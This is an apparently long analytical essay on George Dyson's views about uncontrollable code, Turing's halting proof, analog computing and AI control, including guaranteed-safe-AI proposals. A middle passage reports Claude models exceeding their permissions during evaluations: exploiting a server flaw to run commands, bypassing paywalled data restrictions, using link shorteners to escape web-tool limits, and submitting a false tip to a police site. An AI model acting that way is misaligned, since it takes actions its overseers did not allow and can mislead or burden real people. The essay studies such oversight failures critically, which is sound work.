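From 2005 to 2019 the rate rose about 3,000-fold, or roughly 1.8-fold a year, which is a little less than doubling. Up to 2012 it slightly more than doubled each year, still well short of "way, way, way more". The jump between 2012 and 2013 probably means Dyson had found a different estimate, since factories are unlikely to have tripled their output in a year. His later figures look reasonable. Fourmilab (2015) compares transistor production with the number of galaxies, and its numbers work out to about 8 trillion transistors a second.

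The table counts new transistors, not all those in use. If production grows steadily and people discard few chips, the total eventually grows at the same rate, so the comparison with Dyson's statement is fair.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) gives a faster rate for AI chips alone. It estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These figures measure the computing power of new AI chips, while Dyson's count includes transistors in everything from memory cards to washing machines. Computing power can also grow faster than the number of transistors if designers use them better. Neither measure shows how much code gets copied or what it does, which is what Dyson most wanted to know.

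He ended the 2013 seminar by comparing two ways of building boats. Arctic kayak builders have little wood, so they make a light frame and cover it with skin. Builders in the tropics have plenty, so they make dugout canoes by carving wood away. Dyson thought people now had so much information that they had to become dugout builders. He defined "big data" as what happened when storing information became cheaper than deciding to throw it away.

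### Turing's proof and the digital dictatorship

In 1936 Turing took up the decision problem, which is to find a mechanical procedure for determining whether any given mathematical statement is provable. He showed that no such procedure exists. Dyson told Kelly that this also means you cannot predict what software will do by inspecting it, and that the only way to find out is to run it. He concluded that mathematics, not politics, would prevent any government or company from ever having a "complete digital dictatorship".

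The mathematics is sound. Today people usually explain it through the halting problem, which asks whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. The proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. Given the text of any program and any input, it always answers correctly whether the program will stop.
2. Use the checker to build a new program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and asks the checker whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
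3. If the checker answers "it stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker answers "it runs for ever", Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Contrary stops, the checker must have answered "it runs for ever", which was wrong. If Contrary runs for ever, the checker must have answered "it stops", which was also wrong.
5. So a perfect checker cannot exist.

Step 4 is possible because a program's text is itself a string of digits, which a program can read like any other data.

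A ruler would care more about what a program does than about whether it stops, but the proof also applies to what programs do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. For any program P that deletes nothing, a programmer could write a new program that runs P and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

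Running the program helps less than Dyson suggested, because it gives you an answer only if the program stops. A program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

### Predicting and controlling

The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. For example, a program that starts with a positive whole number, keeps subtracting 1 and stops at 0 is certain to stop. Engineers can prove things about much larger programs. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. A checker can also answer "don't know", and a cautious government can ban every program that gets that answer.

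Turing's imaginary machine also had unlimited memory, which real computers do not. A machine with 3 bits of memory has only 8 possible states. If each state determines the next, a program still running after 8 steps must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. This method works in principle for any computer cut off from outside input, but it is hopeless in practice even for the Institute machine, whose 40,960 bits (5 kilobytes) allow 2⁴⁰⁹⁶⁰ states, or about 10^12,330. A computer checking a billion states a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10²⁷. Dyson could give up the strict proof and still say that nobody can check every possible state of even 5 kilobytes of memory.

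The weakest step in his argument is the inference that code cannot be controlled because its behaviour cannot be fully predicted. Dictators have always ruled people whose behaviour they could not fully predict, and a government can likewise control computers without knowing what every possible program would do. It can permit only the programs it has approved, disconnect a computer from the network or switch it off.

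Dyson supplied some of the evidence against his own conclusion. In the Edge interview he described Apple's devices as "a closed numerical system" that the company was rapidly expanding. In WNYC's radio interview *Alan Turing, Digital Pioneer*, he called networked computers extremely dangerous in the hands of the wrong government, because their potential for surveillance is unlimited. A government can conduct surveillance just by recording what people do, without predicting what their software will do. He called Turing the "patron saint of the NSA", the American electronic spy agency, but also a hero to people who hope computers will set them free.

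Dyson's argument is strongest for an open network, where anyone can run new code. Any filter that checks programs before they run and always gives an answer will let some harmful ones through or block some harmless ones. A digital dictatorship is still possible, but a ruler who wants complete control has to close the network and lose a lot of useful software. Dyson later also doubted that anyone could build "provably good" AI.

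### Computers that write instructions for each other

Dyson told Kelly that computers spend 99 percent of their time waiting for people. He added that more and more computation was happening without people "as computers write instructions for each other", and that Turing had shown nobody could supervise it. In 2012, computers wrote instructions for each other mostly in the modest sense that programs called compilers turned people's code into machine instructions, as they had for decades.

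By 2026 it was true in a much stronger sense. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed in its stock-market filing that Claude now writes about 90 percent of the company's code, as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported in October. In an amended filing, Anthropic put the September share at over 90 percent and said that each engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

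No engineer can read 45 times as much code with the same care, so these figures support Dyson's worry about supervision. But they measure who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do or whether to use it. Anthropic can still test, reject or undo Claude's changes.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, shows what happens when supervision falls behind. It describes four kinds of behaviour that the company had not intended. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

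In one case, on 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

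Nobody had predicted this, as Dyson would have expected, and nobody stopped the model from sending the form. But a spam filter caught the tip, Anthropic found the case and told the police, and the company began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which did not require predicting what a model would do. Supervision 81 days late may be good enough for a tip in a spam folder, but it would have been no use in the flash crash, when only a rule that was already running could act in time.

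### The wilderness and the biologists

Dyson thought people should find it "reassuring" that the digital universe would always be a wilderness and never a national park. He repeated the idea to Danaylov (2012) in July 2012, in *George Dyson on Turing's Cathedral*, along with Henry David Thoreau's line "In wildness is the preservation of the world." This was partly personal for Dyson, who told Kelly that living alone in the Canadian forest had taught him to spot the trails living things leave, and that he later saw similar tracks in the digital universe.

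A digital wilderness can protect people from a dictator, but it doesn't protect them from harmful code. If a government can't screen all code, a hospital can't either. One of Dyson's own stories illustrates the problem. When he returned to the basement room where the Institute's engineers had started building their computer, he found that it was now the main server room. One powerful machine there ran full-time to block self-replicating code. Dyson took this as a sign of Barricelli's success, but the Institute was clearly spending money to keep such code out.

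Not everyone was reassured. Edge's *Mystery of Big Data's Parallel Universe Brings Fear, and a Thrill* (2012) summed up his Edge interview by suggesting that it was "perhaps time to be afraid". Dyson himself gave Altena three frightening futures and one happy one:

- The system collapses, and most people die because they can't find food without their phones.
- Machines look after the people who tend them, and the rest become unnecessary.
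- People slowly lose their intelligence because machines need only contented caretakers.
- People gain free time and wealth and use them carefully, and worldwide computing ends war.

He did not say how likely any of them was, but he said people should understand the tools they use so that they don't hand all the power to machines.

Dyson's own description of software also makes wild code seem less likely. He told WNYC that programming is a "brittle system", in which the housekeeping has to be perfect or the program crashes. A random change is therefore much more likely to break a program than to improve it, and code that nobody maintains will often stop working.

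When Kelly asked what people should do about this, Dyson replied, "Hire biologists!" He thought it made no sense for a technology company to have 3,000 software engineers and not one biologist. On Edge he also asked for cosmologists to consider what the digital universe might become in 10,000 years, and for more people like Barricelli who would simply observe it. He told Altena that people focus too much on fast things and need "slow calculation" for long-term problems such as climate change.

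The advice to observe follows from Turing's proof more directly than the claim about dictatorship does. If you can't always tell from a program's text what it will do, you have to watch what it does. Anthropic did this when it sorted Claude's unexpected actions into four kinds. Field biologists use a similar method, but unlike Anthropic, they usually can't retrain what they study.

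## Analog machines that no one programs: the talks and interviews from 2015 on

Until 2013 Dyson's warnings were mostly about digital code. In his 2015 essay on machines that think, he wrote that people should worry less about digital computers controlling them and more about analog ones. This changes his argument about control, because a programmer can still change digital code that nobody can fully check, but an analog machine, as Dyson describes it, has no code to change.

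### A folded string

In his essay *The Third Law*, Dyson (2019) explains analog computing with the problem of finding the middle of a road. Suppose the road is 731 centimetres wide and the tape measure shows only whole centimetres. Half of 731 is 365.5, so the digital answer has to be 365 or 366. The analog method is to lay a string across the road and fold it in half to mark the middle. The string may stretch, and its ends may not line up perfectly, but it has no smallest unit.

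Dyson admits there is no precise line between digital and analog computing. In general, digital machines work with whole numbers, strict logic and separate time steps, while analog machines work with quantities that vary smoothly. An analog machine's complexity lies in how its parts are connected, and the machine can tolerate errors that a digital machine has to correct. Many things combine the two. A tree, for example, responds continuously to its surroundings but also adds one ring a year.

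He thinks nature similarly uses digital code for heredity and analog systems for control. DNA is a string of separate letters, so a cell can copy it accurately, and changing one letter can produce a new variety. In the 2015 essay he called this sensitivity to small changes "a crippling handicap" for controlling behaviour from one millisecond to the next, because a small error could have a large effect. Nervous systems have no such code, and they learn to control their bodies and some of their surroundings.

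The division is less tidy than this. Cells also use their genes for control. A bacterium, for example, switches on the genes for digesting lactose after lactose appears. Engineers have trusted digital computers to steer airliners since the 1980s, but they have to plan for errors, usually by running several computers at once and comparing their answers.

In 2015 Dyson predicted that digital computers might eventually think, "but only by growing up to become analog computers, first". In a vacuum tube, the flow of electrons matters rather than any single electron, and he argued that large networks now treat bits the same way. Each click on a web page is digital, for example, but a ranking system may respond only to the rate of clicks, so one click more or less makes no difference. Such a network is analog at a higher level although every chip in it is digital, so the change Dyson predicted would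 not require new hardware.

This version of the forecast is hard to disprove, because if a digital computer ever thinks, Dyson can say that it must have become analog in the process.

### The argument over noise

In his 2019 talk on wild AI, Dyson explained the distinction mathematically. A line contains infinitely many points, and half the line contains just as many, because each point x in the half can be paired with the point 2x in the whole. He claimed that "the smallest analog system has the full power of the continuum". Digital machines, no matter how many people build, remain within the countable infinities.

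However, the countable infinity also stays the same size when halved, so halving does not distinguish the two infinities. Each whole number n can be paired with the even number 2n, which means there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Any real collection of transistors is finite anyway.

Danny Hillis, the computer designer, asked whether Dyson was making too much of the difference between continuous and discrete. "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it," Dyson said. Hillis said both analog and digital machines have to deal with noise, the small random disturbances in any physical signal. Analog systems filter out some frequencies, and digital systems allow only certain signal levels. He considered this an engineering choice and saw "nothing fundamental about computation" in it. He added that cutting a real signal in half doubles the noise relative to the signal that remains.

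The physicist Seth Lloyd said that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had resolved the question in the 1940s. Shannon's formula gives the most information that a noisy continuous signal can carry reliably:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the number of bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies available) in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. A good telephone line has a bandwidth of roughly 3,000 hertz and a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 1,000, so log₂(1,001) is about 9.97 and C is about 30,000 bits per second.

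A signal with that bandwidth can take 6,000 independent values a second. Noise blurs each value, so a receiver can distinguish only about 32 levels, or 5 bits, which gives 6,000 × 5 = 30,000 bits a second. If the signal's height is halved and the noise stays the same, as in Hillis's example, the power ratio drops to 250, the receiver can distinguish about 16 levels, and the rate falls to about 24,000 bits a second. Halving a real signal therefore loses one bit from every value, although halving a mathematical line loses nothing.

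Neil Gershenfeld, another physicist, added that analog precision takes power. He said that for a given system, the size of the fluctuations multiplied by the power consumed is constant, so halving the fluctuations doubles the power. By that rule, ten more bits of precision would take about 1,000 times the power (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A digital adder needs only about twice as much circuitry to handle 20 bits as to handle 10. Hillis said that digital precision also takes a great deal of power, and that engineers had pushed digital methods too far. The two points are compatible if analog circuits use less power for rough answers and digital circuits use less for exact ones.

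Hillis also objected that "analog" has two unrelated senses. It can mean continuous, or it can mean that a computation has the same structure as the thing it represents, as a map does. He said that whether a machine stores its instructions separately or has them built into its structure was another issue.

Dyson's reply rested on that last issue. Nature builds very intelligent systems without any digital programming, he said, and "We're so obsessed that there has to be an algorithm." You can change a bit in a program and get a different outcome, but he thought a large analog control system has no such program. Shannon's formula doesn't refute this claim, because a limit on how much information a signal carries has no bearing on whether anyone wrote instructions for using it. But the claim no longer depends on the continuum, and "unprogrammed" could replace "analog" in it.

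Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, a talk to the same group, shared Dyson's interest in intelligence in the wild but described the history in the opposite direction. In his account, systems begin as analog interactions and then develop a separate digital part to handle information, as chemistry led to DNA and human culture to writing. In the discussion of Dyson's talk, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths mentioned an experiment that supports this. People copied one another's tunes on slide whistles, which can play any pitch, and the tunes quickly turned into separate, repeated elements. Such elements are easier to copy through noise, so becoming more digital can help a system that has to pass on what it learns.

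### Three laws

In *The Third Law*, Dyson uses three "laws of artificial intelligence" to argue that people will not be able to control intelligent machines by understanding them.

He credits the first to the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby and states it as the rule that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. Ashby's own wording in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), "only variety can destroy variety", was narrower. By variety he meant the number of different states. If a regulator has 3 possible responses to 12 possible disturbances, and no response gives the same result against two different disturbances, it can reduce the number of results to 12 ÷ 3 = 4 at best. It needs 12 responses to get the same result every time.

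That condition matters because one response often works against many disturbances. A thermostat with two responses, on and off, keeps a house warm despite wind, open doors and visitors. It can be far simpler than the house because it only has to control the temperature. Similarly, a person can disconnect a server without being as complex as what runs on it.

Hillis applied Ashby's law to corporations, which he regards as hybrids of people and technology that already have goals of their own. He argued that no individual can control a corporation, because no individual has as many states as a corporation does. The psychologist Alison Gopnik replied that people had become healthier and had fewer accidents as corporations and nation states grew. Hillis answered with a weaker and more plausible claim than the one he drew from Ashby, saying that it was a matter of the balance of power and that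 people still had some influence.

The second law comes from von Neumann. In Dyson's version, a complex system is by definition its own simplest description. Von Neumann was more tentative. In a 1948 lecture, he discussed how people recognise that two shapes are alike and suggested that the wiring of the visual brain might be the simplest definition of that ability.

The law is too broad as a definition of complexity. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 coin tosses, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. Nearly every random string is therefore close to its own simplest description, yet it does nothing intelligent. Today's AI models, by contrast, are often not their own simplest descriptions, because companies train smaller models to imitate much of what larger ones do.

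The third law, Dyson's own, is that any system simple enough to understand will be too simple to behave intelligently, and any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand. He gives no proof, and whether the law is true depends on how much of a system one must grasp to count as understanding it. Nobody can follow every step of a chess program that examines millions of positions a second, but its programmers know why it works.

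Trained neural networks are a better test. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network gives good answers. Interpretability researchers then try to work out what the weights do. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained one small network almost completely. It had learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, by turning the numbers into angles and adding rotations. That network was simple enough to understand and could do only one kind of sum.

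Larger models have been harder to explain. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as children learn at school. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only part of what happened. By 2026 people could explain pieces of a large model's behaviour but not the whole. This fits the third law so far, but it doesn't show that a full explanation is impossible.

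### The loophole and "provably good" AI

Dyson points out a loophole in the third law: people can build something without understanding it. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. The law is therefore less reassuring than it might seem to anyone who assumes that people must understand intelligence to build it.

The loophole is the strongest part of the essay, and Turing had already described it for digital machines. In his 1950 paper, he proposed teaching a machine as one teaches a child, and remarked that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside. The loophole therefore comes from learning and doesn't require an analog machine.

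From this Dyson concludes, "Provably 'good' AI is a myth." He thinks people's relationship with true AI will always be a matter of faith. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who contributed to the same 2019 collection, *Possible Minds*, has argued for the opposite goal of "provably beneficial" machines. In 2024 Russell, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others set out a plan called *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

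- A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification within that model.

This can get around the loophole, because the proof can be about what an AI produces rather than how it thinks. Suppose an AI that nobody understands writes a control program for a lift. The verifier only has to prove that the program never opens the doors between floors. If it finds no proof, nobody installs the program.

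The guarantee is only as good as the other two parts. If a door sensor fails in a way that the world model leaves out, the proof doesn't cover it. "The doors stay shut between floors" is also much easier to write as mathematics than "the AI is good". Dyson is probably right that nobody will prove a general AI good in every situation, but testing is an alternative to faith. Engineers trust an aircraft wing because they have bent similar wings until they broke. Such tests are weaker than proof, but they can show that the trust was misplaced.

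### Control in the "Analogia" interviews and after

*Analogia* (2020) puts these ideas into a history of four epochs. Lapham's Quarterly's *George Dyson* (2021) quotes the passage to introduce a podcast about the book. In the first epoch, people made tools by hand and nature was in control. In the second, machines made other machines. In the third, digital codes began copying themselves. In the fourth, Dyson writes, machines and nature took each other's side, and humans were "still in the loop but no longer in control."

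*The Third Law* traces airline booking back to SAGE, an air-defence network that the United States built in the 1950s. SAGE needed a live map of commercial flights to pick out hostile aircraft, and it led to Sabre, the first system for booking airline seats in real time. Dyson argues that Sabre and its successors began as maps of the available seats and came to control where airliners flew, perhaps with nobody in a control room. He made the same argument about live traffic maps.

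As with Google's search engine, though, people still had power over Sabre. American Airlines owned and ran it, and for years listed its own flights ahead of its competitors' because travel agents tended to book whatever appeared first. U.S. regulators banned the practice in 1984.

AI and You's *095* (2022), a podcast from April, covered Dyson's view that computer companies were missing out on analog computing. ChatGPT appeared seven months later. Nathans & Roncast's *Sorry, Alan* (2023), a podcast released in December, has his most interesting remarks since then, although he recorded it before late October and did not mention ChatGPT. He returned to the subject of Los Alamos, where scientists had all the freedom they wanted on condition that they built a bomb. People often call this a deal with the devil. Dyson suggested that the devil might have wanted the computers, since a thermonuclear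 war never came but computers took over the world. He asked people who work in technology to keep that possibility in mind. The story is more a parable than an argument, and it leaves out that the bombs still exist.

In May 2025, Malik passed on Dyson's worry about helpful AI, which he got from the photographer Christopher Michel. Michel's profile, National Academies' *George Dyson*, describes an April visit to Dyson's home and boat workshop in Bellingham, Washington, and gives the worry in Michel's words, not Dyson's. The worry applies equally to digital and analog machines.

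### Learned behaviour on digital chips

In the 2023 podcast, Dyson also said that if Turing were alive he would tell people they were "nuts" to expect real AI from "defined formal codes". He said it would come from somewhere else and that "we haven't at all got there yet". As evidence he cited Turing's Princeton work on oracle machines, which Dyson had called "non-deterministic" in 2019.

That reading is doubtful. An oracle machine is an ordinary Turing machine that can also get answers from an imaginary oracle to questions that no machine can answer. Given the oracle's answer, the machine's next step is fixed. Turing used the idea to study the limits of logic, and when he wrote about thinking machines in 1950, he had digital computers in mind.

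It is also unclear whether a language model counts as a defined formal code. The program that runs one is a formal code, but it contains no rules for answering a question about kayaks. Wright (2026), in an excerpt from a book on AI, recalls that in 1983 he and most people in the field assumed that somebody would have to build the meanings of words into a machine. Today's models instead learn those meanings in training. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, goes further in the WNYC Studios interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, saying that large AI systems are much more like people than like computer programs.

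So Dyson was right that machine intelligence would come from networks whose behaviour nobody programmed line by line, but wrong if he meant that it would need something other than digital computers. The table separates the properties that he groups under the word "analog".

| | Works with continuous signals | Learns its behaviour | People can copy it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | No | No | Yes |
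| Language model on ordinary chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trained network on an analog chip | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brain | Partly | Yes | No |

The brain is only partly continuous because a nerve pulse either happens or doesn't, while the rate of pulses varies smoothly.

Language models also don't fully fit Dyson's claim that analog systems tolerate errors. In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues removed one of a model's roughly 7 billion weights, and it could no longer produce sensible text. Removing thousands of other large weights did little harm. Changing a single number in that model could therefore produce a very different outcome, much as it can in a program.

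The last column of the table matters most for control. *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence* (2024), notes on a talk by Hinton, explains that a digital network is in a sense immortal because people can copy its weights to new hardware indefinitely. A network that has learned to use the quirks of one analog device is lost when that device fails. Hinton calls this "mortal computation" and expects it to use much less energy but be less powerful.

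Hinton fears digital intelligence, while Dyson fears the analog kind. Today's models give both of them reason to worry, because nobody wrote the models' behaviour and anyone with the weights can run as many copies as their hardware allows. But exact copying also helps researchers, who can stop a model, change one weight, run it again on the same question and compare the results, which nobody can do with a brain.

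*The Third Law* made a stronger forecast, that chips would increasingly contain actual neural networks instead of simulating them. Such chips exist. In one common design, each weight is the conductance of a tiny component, or how easily current flows through it. Applying 0.2 volts across a component of 10 microsiemens produces a current of 2 microamps, and applying 0.3 volts across one of 20 microsiemens produces 6 microamps. If both feed the same wire, it carries 8 microamps, so the circuit has done two multiplications and an addition without a program specifying each step.

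In 2023, IBM researchers described a chip of this kind with 35 million such components and ran speech recognition on it. In October 2025, a team at Peking University reported analog circuits that solved sets of equations to 24-bit precision. The team got around the problem Gershenfeld described by starting with a rough answer and correcting it repeatedly. Intel's Hala Point, a brain-inspired machine from 2024 with more than a billion artificial neurons, however, uses digital circuits.

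In 2026 the leading language models still ran on digital chips. Many of those chips compute with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, and at that low precision analog circuits can compete on energy use. If analog hardware takes over, the reason is more likely to be lower electricity bills than any extra computing ability from using continuous values, and its owners will no longer be able to make exact copies of their models.
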